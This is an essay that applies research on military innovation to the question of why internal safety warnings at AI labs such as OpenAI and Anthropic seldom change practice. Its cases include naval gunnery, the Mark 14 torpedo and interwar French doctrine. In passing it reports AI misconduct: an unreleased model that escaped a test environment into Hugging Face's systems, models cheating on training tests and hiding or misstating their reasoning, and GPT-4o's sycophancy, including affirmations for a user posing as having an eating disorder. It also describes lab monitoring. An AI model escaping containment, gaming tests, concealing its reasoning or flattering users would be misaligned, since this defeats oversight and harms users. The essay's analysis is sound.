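# Why internal safety warnings fail to change practice at AI labs: what military innovation research shows

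## What is an internal safety warning, and when has it changed a lab's practice?

An internal safety warning is a statement, made inside an AI lab by someone who works for or advises it, that a model, plan or procedure carries a safety risk. The labs discussed here are mostly frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in these companies sometimes warn that a model is not ready or that a test is not good enough, and the company carries on anyway. Political scientists and historians have spent forty years on a similar problem in armed forces, studying why an army or navy keeps its way of fighting when some of its own officers think it is wrong, and what finally makes it change. Their theories are about armed forces, so applying them to AI labs is an inference.

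This is an invented example of an ordinary warning. Nine days before a release, an engineer who tests a model's knowledge of biology notices that the tests ran without the web-search tool that customers will have. She writes to the lab's safety advisers that the scores are probably too low. The advisers recommend delaying the release by two weeks to retest the model. The chief executive reads the recommendation, decides that the other protections are strong enough, releases the model on schedule, and promises that the next model's tests will include the tool.

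### From a test result to a release

A release decision starts with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The lab's safety framework, a published policy, says which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out one such procedure, though other labs may put different people in charge of the same steps. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each kind has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

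Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections guard against it, and how well they work. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

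The panel can only advise. OpenAI states that its leaders may decide without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The same leaders appoint the panel's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The panel also commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing risk. It therefore has to persuade the people who also run the business to act on a warning, though these rules don't show that executives often overrule it.

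The framework provides for fewer checks when OpenAI decides to train a model or let staff use it. It covers internal AI agents only if they are a substantial step up in capability, and it provides for tests partway through training only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, remained an aspiration. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safeguards for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal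 use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Where a warning can enter

The invented engineer raised her warning at the testing stage, and OpenAI has anticipated her objection. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do. The next place to raise a warning is the Safeguards Report, whose writers are supposed to list any notable limitations in their information. After that comes the panel, which may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to.

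When executives accept a risk, OpenAI promises to document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This could strengthen a later warning, because an employee could show that one of those conditions has been met rather than only disagree with the decision. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information.

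Any employee can go outside this sequence to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company is carrying it out. That wording less clearly covers a worry that the thresholds themselves are too high. After release, OpenAI expects to learn of safety incidents through employee reports, automated monitoring, users, regulators and the press. Employees have had another opportunity to raise concerns since November 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its systems from within, under protocols that include discussions with employees.

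These openings work much better for some warnings than for others. A tester who reports a bad score is following the procedure. An engineer who says the test itself was wrong is criticising her colleagues' work shortly before a deadline. Someone who thinks the lab should not train its next model at all has no obvious place in the procedure to say so.

### Five steps of uptake

"Did the lab listen?" is too vague a question to settle. Uptake, meaning how far a warning got, is easier to judge in five steps. Here is how the invented case scores, with some further history supplied:

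1. Received. The advisers and the chief executive both read the engineer's warning.
2. Answered with reasons. The chief executive writes back to explain why the other protections are enough.
3. Written rule changed. The lab's testing manual now calls for tests with every tool that customers will have.
4. Practice changed. Testers give the next model the search tool.
5. Change kept when it became costly. A year later a rival announces a launch, the full test would take ten days, and the lab skips it.

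The warning reached the fourth step but failed at the fifth, so it would look like a success to someone who read only the manual and a failure to someone who looked only at the first release.

A low score is sometimes the right outcome, because some warnings are mistaken and should go no further than a good answer at the second step. In *Military Innovation Studies*, a review of research on armed forces, Griffin (2017) complains that scholars seldom study refusals to reform that turned out to be correct. A history of labs that counted every unheeded warning as an error would have the same bias.

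A change can also be too local to count as the fourth step, which requires the lab's practice to change and not just one team's. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, which found that adaptation by units in the field did not prove that the army as a whole had learned anything, and may even have reduced the pressure on it to learn. The equivalent at a lab would be a team that fixes its own tests while every other team goes on as before.

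### Why a new rule is not yet a new practice

Lab practice is what a lab does when it trains, tests, uses and releases models, rather than what its policies say. The nearest military term is doctrine, an armed force's accepted view of how it will fight. Doctrine is more than a manual because it shapes training, equipment and promotions, and an army can print a new manual without changing any of these.

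Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show several ways a lab's practice can differ from its written rules. One of its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that applies only above some level of capability has this weakness, because staff who underestimate a model can follow the rule without applying its protections.

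The people who carry out a policy can change while its wording stays the same. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that the division of the work is not in dispute, and that OpenAI says the leaders of its research on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all report to its head of safety. It is unclear whether this weakens the assessments. The part of the 2025 framework that covers decision-making gives duties to the advisory panel, the executives and the board, but none to a Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without changing that part.

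A lab can also change its practice before it changes its written policy. When OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, it had already been applying new monitoring for eleven days whenever its Astra model used tools. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin puts the extra computing required at about 20%. These are the company's own figures, but using that much more computing is better evidence of changed practice than a new paragraph in a policy.

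Astra is a fairly good candidate for an internal warning that reached the fourth step. OpenAI's assessment that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity was the kind of warning the framework asks for, and the company paused work on Astra in response. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, its first at that level, and said the model required stronger safeguards. But the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks before the pause, so OpenAI was reacting to both a test result and an accident. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the test result would have achieved alone.

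The fifth step is even harder to observe, because it takes time and a situation in which following the rule is a burden to the lab. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and it was doing so when Astra came close to that level. Only the lab's later conduct would show whether such a revision tightened a rule that was too loose or loosened one that had just become hard to follow.

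### Why scholars went back to 1919–1939

Armed forces have a longer record than labs do, and the years between the world wars have had an outsized influence on theories of military innovation. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which did the most to found the field, tests its argument on Britain, France and Germany in that period. Elizabeth Kier later used French doctrine from the same years to argue that culture is important, and Williamson Murray and Allan Millett edited a volume on innovation in the period.

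The period between the world wars is useful to study because military technology changed quickly, but no full-scale war between great powers showed which officers had understood it. In twenty years, aircraft went from fabric-covered biplanes to all-metal monoplanes, and tanks, radio and aircraft carriers developed alongside them. Smaller wars, such as the one in Spain, provided limited evidence that each side could interpret in its own way. An officer who thought the doctrine was wrong had to argue from exercises, analogies and forecasts against superiors who had the same evidence and outranked him. After the Second World War, historians could compare these arguments with what had happened.

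People who give warnings at a lab are in much the same position as military innovators in peacetime. They have test results and forecasts of harm, but often no event that would settle the matter. Modern armed forces still have this problem. *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, an article in Small Wars Journal, notes that there are few opportunities to evaluate most recent military innovations under real conditions.

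The interwar period is an imperfect test. Griffin points out that historians still dispute how the armies developed, and that Robert Doughty's respected account of French doctrine differs in important respects from both Posen's and Kier's. A comparison with labs depends on why armies chose their doctrines, but the war showed only which doctrines failed.

### Four explanations of military change

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed the research and sorted it into four schools. The predictions about labs below are extrapolations from their theories.

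- The civil-military school holds that armed forces change when civilians with power over them join up with mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians to reshape the force; a lab would then act on a warning when a board, court or government took it up with help from someone inside.
- The inter-service school looks to rivalry between an army, a navy and an air force over missions and money; a lab would act on a warning when that gave it an edge over other labs, and resist when it might fall behind them.
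- The intra-service school looks to competition between branches of one force, such as battleship officers and aviators in a navy; a warning would change practice once the people who gave it, or their allies, had won senior posts and resources inside the lab.
- The cultural school looks to the shared assumptions that make some options seem natural to an organisation's members and others unthinkable; a lab would act on warnings that fitted its idea of itself and have trouble even understanding the rest.

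A passage in OpenAI's 2025 framework fits the inter-service prediction rather well. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The rules therefore explicitly account for competition between labs, although the passage alone does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered its requirements for this reason.

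Most episodes are harder to assign to one school. One example is the monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026. A cultural theorist could call it the result of a shock, one of three routes to change that Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff describe (the others are leaders who reshape the culture and imitation of other armed forces). An intra-service theorist would ask whether safety staff had gained influence over the training teams that summer, and a civil-military theorist would look for pressure from the board or from governments. All three might find some supporting evidence. Griffin sees this as a weakness of the whole field because the schools have mostly added to one another's accounts instead of competing to explain the same events, and so have had few chances to prove one another wrong.

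The field has grown a great deal since Grissom's survey. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made Western armed forces anxious to understand their failures and gave researchers unusual access. According to Griffin, research that takes culture seriously has largely dominated the field since then, but most of these researchers don't claim that culture causes change by itself. They tend to treat outside threats and new technology as the causes, and think culture shapes how armed forces respond.

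Grissom had also complained that all four schools looked mainly at change from the top down, and many scholars responded with studies of soldiers who adapted in the field. Nearly all of those soldiers were at war, where the enemy quickly showed them what did not work. Griffin found few good studies of bottom-up learning in peacetime, and could not say whether junior people have little influence outside war or whether researchers have not looked. An engineer who warns her lab about a test is trying to change practice from below with no enemy to prove her right, which is the situation military research has studied least.

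## How do organisations dismiss warnings they have heard?

The people in charge can hear a warning and still answer it in ways that change nothing. In *Systems of Denial*, Hill and Gerras (2016), who teach at the US Army War College, sorted these answers into three kinds. They adapted their scheme from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how scientists protect a favourite theory from awkward results. The scheme covers responses to anomalies, which are events, ideas or technologies that contradict an organisation's assumptions about how it will win. An internal warning at a lab often reports an anomaly, so the scheme carries over fairly easily, although Hill and Gerras wrote only about armed forces and businesses.

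### Three ways to answer a warning

The easiest way to dismiss a warning is to discredit its source. Officers can say that a critic lacks the rank or expertise to judge, or has not seen the secret information that would change his mind. If that fails, they can question his motives and then his character. When Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Macgregor criticised the US Army's structure and culture in a 1997 book, his opponents treated him as a complainer at best and a heretic at worst. Onlookers tend to side with the underdog, which Hill and Gerras think is why organisations like to let somebody else attack a critic.

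If attacks on the critic's reputation fail, the organisation can discredit the data instead. It can object that he ran the experiment badly, or that the result comes from circumstances unlike its own. American planners made the second objection to France's defeat in Vietnam, arguing that France was a declining colonial power. The organisation can also repeat the experiment under conditions that make it fail, though this takes the most work.

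As a last resort, supporters of a theory can revise it. A military theory predicts that if we do x, y will happen. Its supporters can change what counts as x or y, or add a condition w that must also be present for x to lead to y. Hill and Gerras give the example of a theory that attackers who outnumber defenders by five to one will always succeed. One failed assault would refute it. If its supporters specify attackers "with high morale", no failure can refute it, because they can always say that morale was low. Something like this happened after the British army's heavy losses in the early battles of the Boer War. European strategists who believed in the offensive said that the British had lacked the proper spirit.

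Each of the three responses is sometimes right. Critics can be ignorant, experiments can go wrong, and a good theory may need only a correction. Hill and Gerras suggest that an honest revision makes a theory more testable, while an evasive one makes it less so. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and proposed an undiscovered planet. That was an added condition too, but it could be tested. Two mathematicians calculated where the planet should be, and astronomers looked there and found Neptune.

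Hill and Gerras give no equally clear rule for the other two responses, but one can extend theirs to cover these. An objection to a critic or an experiment is more likely to be honest if the objector says what evidence would answer it and lets someone collect that evidence.

### Sims and the gun trial on dry land

In the 1890s, naval gunners fired from rolling decks with their guns fixed at one angle. A gunner estimated the range, set the barrel, waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1898 a British captain, Percy Scott, noticed that his one good gunner was working the elevating gear back and forth to follow the target. Scott changed the gearing so that every gunner could do this, and mounted the telescopic sights so they no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye. The method became known as continuous-aim firing.

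Morison (1950), a historian and Sims's son-in-law, illustrates the improvement with two results. In 1899 five American ships fired at an old lightship from 1,600 yards for five minutes each and hit its sails twice. Six years later, at the same range, one naval gunner hit a target 15 times in a minute.

William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott on the China Station in 1900, tried it on his own ship and got remarkable scores. Over two years he sent Washington 13 official reports with records from British and American ships, descriptions of the equipment and an account of the training. At first nobody replied. The two bureaus that received the reports filed them away, and cockroaches ate parts of some. Sims then deliberately used shocking language and sent copies to other officers, so that Washington could no longer ignore him.

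The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's guns, answered that American equipment was as good as British. It concluded that any fault must lie with the gunners, whom the ships' officers were responsible for training. It also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because in its experiments five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

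The bureau had run the experiments on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, which left out the motion that made the method work. At sea, a heavy gun tends to keep its direction while the ship rolls beneath it, so the crew needs much less force to hold it on the target. Gunners on Scott's ships and some American ships were already doing what the bureau had concluded was impossible.

Sims had reached the second of the five steps of uptake, because he had received an answer with reasons and an experiment to support it. The answer was wrong, and the bureau could have found that out by repeating the trial on a ship. Hill and Gerras leave open whether the bureau rigged the result. Morison thinks that some of Sims's opponents honestly disbelieved him, while others were protecting equipment they had designed or a way of life that better gunnery would upset. They could also point out that the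 navy had won the Spanish-American War with the old method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit.

The attacks on Sims himself came last, which reverses the order in Hill and Gerras's scheme. Officials called him a crack-brained egotist and a falsifier of evidence. Morison puts some of the blame on Sims, arguing that his militancy made it hard for self-respecting men to give way without looking weak, though Sims's earlier, polite reports had received no answer.

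Sims got continuous-aim firing adopted by bypassing his superiors. After Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, Sims wrote to him directly, which he later called "the rankest kind of insubordination", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Roosevelt brought him home in late 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. By 1905 continuous-aim firing was the navy's standard method, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series on the history of technology.

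Morison concludes from this that no armed service can reform itself. Details in Hone (2013), *A WWI Naval Officer's Story*, suggest that Sims had more support than that implies. The commander of the Asiatic Fleet had made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington, and Roosevelt had read and admired his earlier reports from Paris. A fellow officer, Albert Key, advised Sims before he wrote to the president. The head of the Bureau of Navigation, one of the two offices that had once ignored Sims, arranged the appointment. The job already existed, and Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, credits its first holder, Albert Niblack, with preparing the way. Roosevelt's intervention was probably decisive, but he had people inside the navy to work with.

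### The torpedo that ran too deep

Forty years later the same bureau was responsible for the Mark 14, the standard torpedo of American submarines. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath a ship. According to HistoryNet, the navy tested the exploder on a real target only once, in 1926, and one of the two shots failed.

Later peacetime tests used a camera in place of the magnetic sensor. According to *H-008-3*, an account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, these tests misled the navy because testers counted a torpedo as a success if it went under the target, as designed. The tests did not reveal that live torpedoes would run about ten feet too deep, where the exploder might not respond to the ship. Weapons and Warfare, a history blog and so a weaker source, reports that tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark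 14 ran four feet too deep, and that the submarine commands were not told.

In December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, and other crews did nearly as badly. Their captains reported that the torpedoes were faulty, but the bureau replied that they were using them wrongly. Hill and Gerras write that the bureau eventually sent an officer to watch a crew. He found no mistakes but still blamed the crews in his report.

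In mid-1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines in the south-west Pacific and had a fishing net strung across a bay at Albany, Western Australia. On June 20 and 21 the submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through it, which the crew had prepared to weigh the same as live ones. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* records that the first two, set to run at 10 feet, tore holes at 25 and 18 feet. The average error was 11 feet, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The bureau rejected the test and suggested that Lockwood save his torpedoes, which were scarce. He repeated it in July with another submarine, and the torpedoes again ran deep. By then the Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success.

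The net test was such good evidence because its result didn't depend on the crews' skill. Even a badly aimed torpedo should run at the depth its crew has set. Lockwood also had the authority, which Sims had lacked, to run his own trial instead of waiting for the bureau to run one.

Lockwood forced the bureau to admit and correct the depth fault in 1942, which exposed two other faults that the depth fault had masked. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, he found in March 1943 that torpedoes were still exploding early or failing to explode. The exploder meant to work on contact was so fragile that a direct hit could crush it. Lockwood's men confirmed this in the summer of 1943 by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping dummy warheads from a height. Hill and Gerras date the solution to that summer, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's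 *H-Gram 008*, problems continued into 1944.

The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* argues that new information requires substantially rewriting the story of the bureau's failure. Historians may yet assign the blame differently, but that would not change the depth of the holes in the net.

### Convoys judged by the wrong number

The Royal Navy's treatment of convoys is an example of the third response, because nobody had to attack a critic or dispute a figure. During the First World War, Britain defeated the German submarine campaign by sailing merchant ships in escorted groups. Naval planners who reviewed the results after the war emphasised that convoy escorts had sunk only 20 of the 178 German submarines destroyed, which made convoys look like a poor weapon.

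The planners had changed what counted as success. Convoys existed to get food and materials to Britain, so a submarine that never found a target had failed even if it went home undamaged. The historian Holger Herwig, whom Hill and Gerras quote, complains that the planners ignored the number that mattered, which was how many merchant ships were safely in port.

The change suited what the navy already believed. Its strategy assumed that victory at sea came from destroying the enemy's fleet, and its officers thought protecting trade was unworthy of their attention. Hill and Gerras argue that the navy's slowness to respond to submarines and adopt convoys nearly ruined Britain twice in 25 years. Their claim needs qualifying for the second war, because the Admiralty ordered convoys at the start in 1939 but didn't have enough escorts or enough training in how to use them.

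Sunk submarines are easy to count, so the new measure was as testable as the old one, and Hill and Gerras's rule would not have ruled it out. One also has to ask whether the measure still tests the original claim that convoys protect shipping.

### A model that "felt" slightly off

A lab executive could give similar responses to the engineer who worries about a biology test, telling her that she has not seen the other safeguards, that she tested an early version of the model, or that the threshold was never meant to cover help that people could get from a web search. Any of these might be true. Real examples are hard to find because labs seldom publish what their staff told them before a release.

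OpenAI did so in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

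Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

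Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. If so, the company had steered them away from the fault they nearly found. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

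The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, and it chose to launch.

The A/B test had a weakness like that of the trial at the Washington Navy Yard. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But the company also looked at these ratings in its A/B tests, where a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well because of its sycophancy. OpenAI does not draw this connection, though it concedes that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the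 problem.

OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin".

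In the longer account, published on May 2, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It said it would now treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

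This case is milder than the naval ones. Nobody attacked the testers or claimed to have refuted them, and they had much less evidence than Sims presented in his 13 reports. A company that stopped every launch because somebody thought the model felt odd would launch very little. OpenAI's account also leaves out how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without knowing that, we can't judge whether ignoring them was careless or just unlucky.

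The warning did reach the third step, a changed rule, but only because of a public failure. The new rule is easier to test than what it replaced, because launching over the testers' clear objections would break it. Outsiders could detect such a breach only if they knew what the testers had said.

### Are the labs' rewritten rules easier to test?

A safety framework is like a military theory. It amounts to a claim that certain protections will keep the risk acceptable if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Hill and Gerras treat the rule that a human must approve every weapon release by an armed drone as this kind of claim. One acceptable exception would overturn the rule. Limiting it to specified conditions is an honest revision, provided that people can check whether those conditions hold.

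OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, called for testing a model each time the effective computing power used in its training doubled. Anyone with access to the training records could have checked whether the company did this. The April 2025 version made tests during training depend on OpenAI's own forecasts instead. Compliance is now harder to check, because skipping a test breaks the rule only if the forecast was alarming.

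OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing a model. Previously, it scored each model after adding protections and could release it only if it scored "medium" or below. Now, the safeguards on a model rated High must "sufficiently" reduce the risk. The new rule is not clearly worse. "Sufficiently" is vaguer than a score, but OpenAI's staff assigned the scores too, and a reader who had their Safeguards Report could dispute their reasons.

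OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its terms of use, and keep the framework for severe harms that it could measure. In Hill and Gerras's terms this redefines x, because a model can no longer cross a threshold in the framework by becoming more persuasive. But the new version lists the criteria a risk must meet before OpenAI will track it, so critics can at least argue that persuasion meets them.

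The clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model is an added condition, the w in the scheme. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has announced the change, as the clause requires, but they would have much more trouble checking that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, it committed to pausing the training of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models' capabilities required. In the February 2026 version, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, and grades its own progress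 on those goals.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from tests of dangerous capabilities whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It also argued that pausing while competitors continued might not make the world safer.

The first of these reasons matters most for testability. Whether Anthropic had kept the old promise depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's tests could not show this, the promise was harder to test than it looked, even though a single training run without the required protections would have broken it. The new commitment to publish risk reports avoids this problem because anyone can see whether a report has appeared.

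But a lab can make a promise easier to check by promising less. Hill and Gerras devised their rule for theories, and a theory usually becomes more testable when it makes a bolder prediction, such as the astronomers' prediction of Neptune. Publishing a report on time is a smaller commitment than stopping a training run. Outsiders can now check more of what Anthropic does, but the decision to stop a training run depends more on its own judgement of the risk and of its competitors.

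## Why can a lab agree with a warning and carry on as before?

The navy's Bureau of Ordnance told William Sims that he was wrong. More puzzlingly, AI labs sometimes agree with the people inside them who give warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd once one understood how serious the stakes were (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), but OpenAI kept building more powerful models.

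Elizabeth Kier's work on the French army offers one explanation. She argues that an organisation's culture can make one response to a constraint seem like the only response, even to people who dislike the result.

### Warnings that executives repeat

Mills (2026) gives the fullest account of the disagreement inside the labs in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

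Researchers had technical reasons for concern. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to succeed in tricking them, and many current safety methods to stop working as a result.

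The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The staff also debated keeping the best models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits first. Mills's sources are anonymous and she doesn't say how many held each view, so her report is good evidence of a split but not of its size.

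Neither company disputed the danger in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, to allow for more security.

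Their executives had been saying similar things for months. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation because AI was moving much faster than policy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. He later published an essay asking the industry to slow down to give researchers time to develop safeguards. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research quoted an essay by Amodei on pacing and added that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", Mills reports. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing the company had published in a while.

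Most of these statements ask for restraint by the whole industry or by governments. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) describes a promise Amodei made about Anthropic alone after its stock-market listing. He said Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough of safety and human control. That is a real commitment, but Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough.

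Such a warning has reached the second of the five steps of uptake, because executives have received and answered it. Their agreement can make it harder to take the warning further. Sims could try to prove the bureau wrong, but an employee can't do that when her chief executive already agrees with her.

### Why French officers ruled out attack

In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996), Kier argues that civilians first make a decision that constrains the army, often thinking more about power at home than about foreign enemies. The army's organisational culture then determines which responses its officers can imagine. Neither the constraint nor the culture explains a doctrine on its own, because an army with a different culture might respond differently to the same constraint.

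In France the political argument was about who would control the soldiers. The Right remembered the workers' revolt of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, and wanted a professional army that would keep order in a crisis. It believed that only years of discipline made soldiers obey without question. The Left feared that obedience and wanted conscripts who served briefly and stayed loyal to the republic. Centre and left-wing parties won control of parliament in 1924, and in 1928 France cut military service from eighteen months to one year. According to Kier, the Left's reasons for wanting shorter service had nothing to do with Germany.

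The army objected to the law but had to plan around it. Its officers believed that a man with less than a year's training could not handle modern equipment or attack with enough spirit. General Eugène Debeney thought most reservists would be good only for the second line, and Marshal Philippe Pétain called the professional army mainly an offensive instrument. On this view, an army of conscripts had to fight defensively. French war plans in the 1920s had called for striking into Germany and cutting it in two, but in 1929 they became openly defensive.

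These plans went with a way of fighting called the "methodical battle". Senior commanders planned each operation in detail, and every unit kept to a strict timetable. This suited troops whom officers did not trust to improvise, but it left little room to exploit an enemy's mistake.

Kier argues that the army could have chosen differently. It had enough money, it knew about German ideas for tank warfare, and French politicians mostly left doctrine to the generals. The German army had successfully used reservists to attack in 1914, and Napoleon had conquered much of Europe with a mass army. Yet even Charles de Gaulle, who campaigned for armoured attacks in the 1930s, wanted only long-serving professionals to carry them out.

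The officers may have exaggerated how useless the conscripts were in order to win back longer service. Kier's best evidence that they were sincere comes from before the First World War. French intelligence had reported that Germany would put young reserve troops in the front line, but French commanders did not believe that such troops could attack. They therefore underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men, a mistake from which the French army had nothing to gain.

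The French case resembles that of the labs because the generals agreed with their critics that something was badly wrong. In 1932 General Maxime Weygand, the army's inspector general, said it was much weaker and less prepared to fight than in 1914. But French officers saw only two remedies: a larger professional army, which parliament would not give them, and a defensive strategy, which they were already preparing to follow.

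France's defeat in 1940 does not prove that its doctrine was wrong. Porch (2000) argues in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that Britain and France lost because they carried out their doctrines badly. Porch (2022) writes in *France in the Age of Total War* that the left-wing Popular Front government paid for one of the world's largest tank forces, but military leaders had no coherent idea of how the different arms would fight together. A government can spend heavily on a danger it takes seriously without changing the plan that the danger calls into question.

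### Was it the conscripts or the British?

Barry Posen looks outside France to explain the same doctrine. He tests two theories, one about how organisations behave and one about the balance of power between states, and finds the second more useful. France was weaker than Germany and needed British help. As Kier summarises his argument, a defensive doctrine kept France from looking aggressive to the British and helped it shift some of the burden of stopping Germany onto its allies.

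If Posen's explanation is right, we would expect French doctrine to have changed as the German threat changed. We would also expect French leaders to have worried about how the British would see their doctrine, and to have avoided provoking Britain in other ways. If Kier's explanation is right, we would expect the change to have followed the conscription law, and officers to have given the law as their reason.

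The timing fits Kier's explanation better. French plans turned defensive in 1929, four years before Hitler took power and began to rearm Germany, and the army repeatedly linked the change to shorter military service. The French had feared a German recovery throughout the 1920s, so Posen could still argue they were thinking ahead. But that fear does not explain why they planned to attack for most of the decade and then stopped. An official report in the early 1920s had argued that France must attack because its population and industry were smaller than Germany's, but ten years later French planners used the same weakness as a reason to defend.

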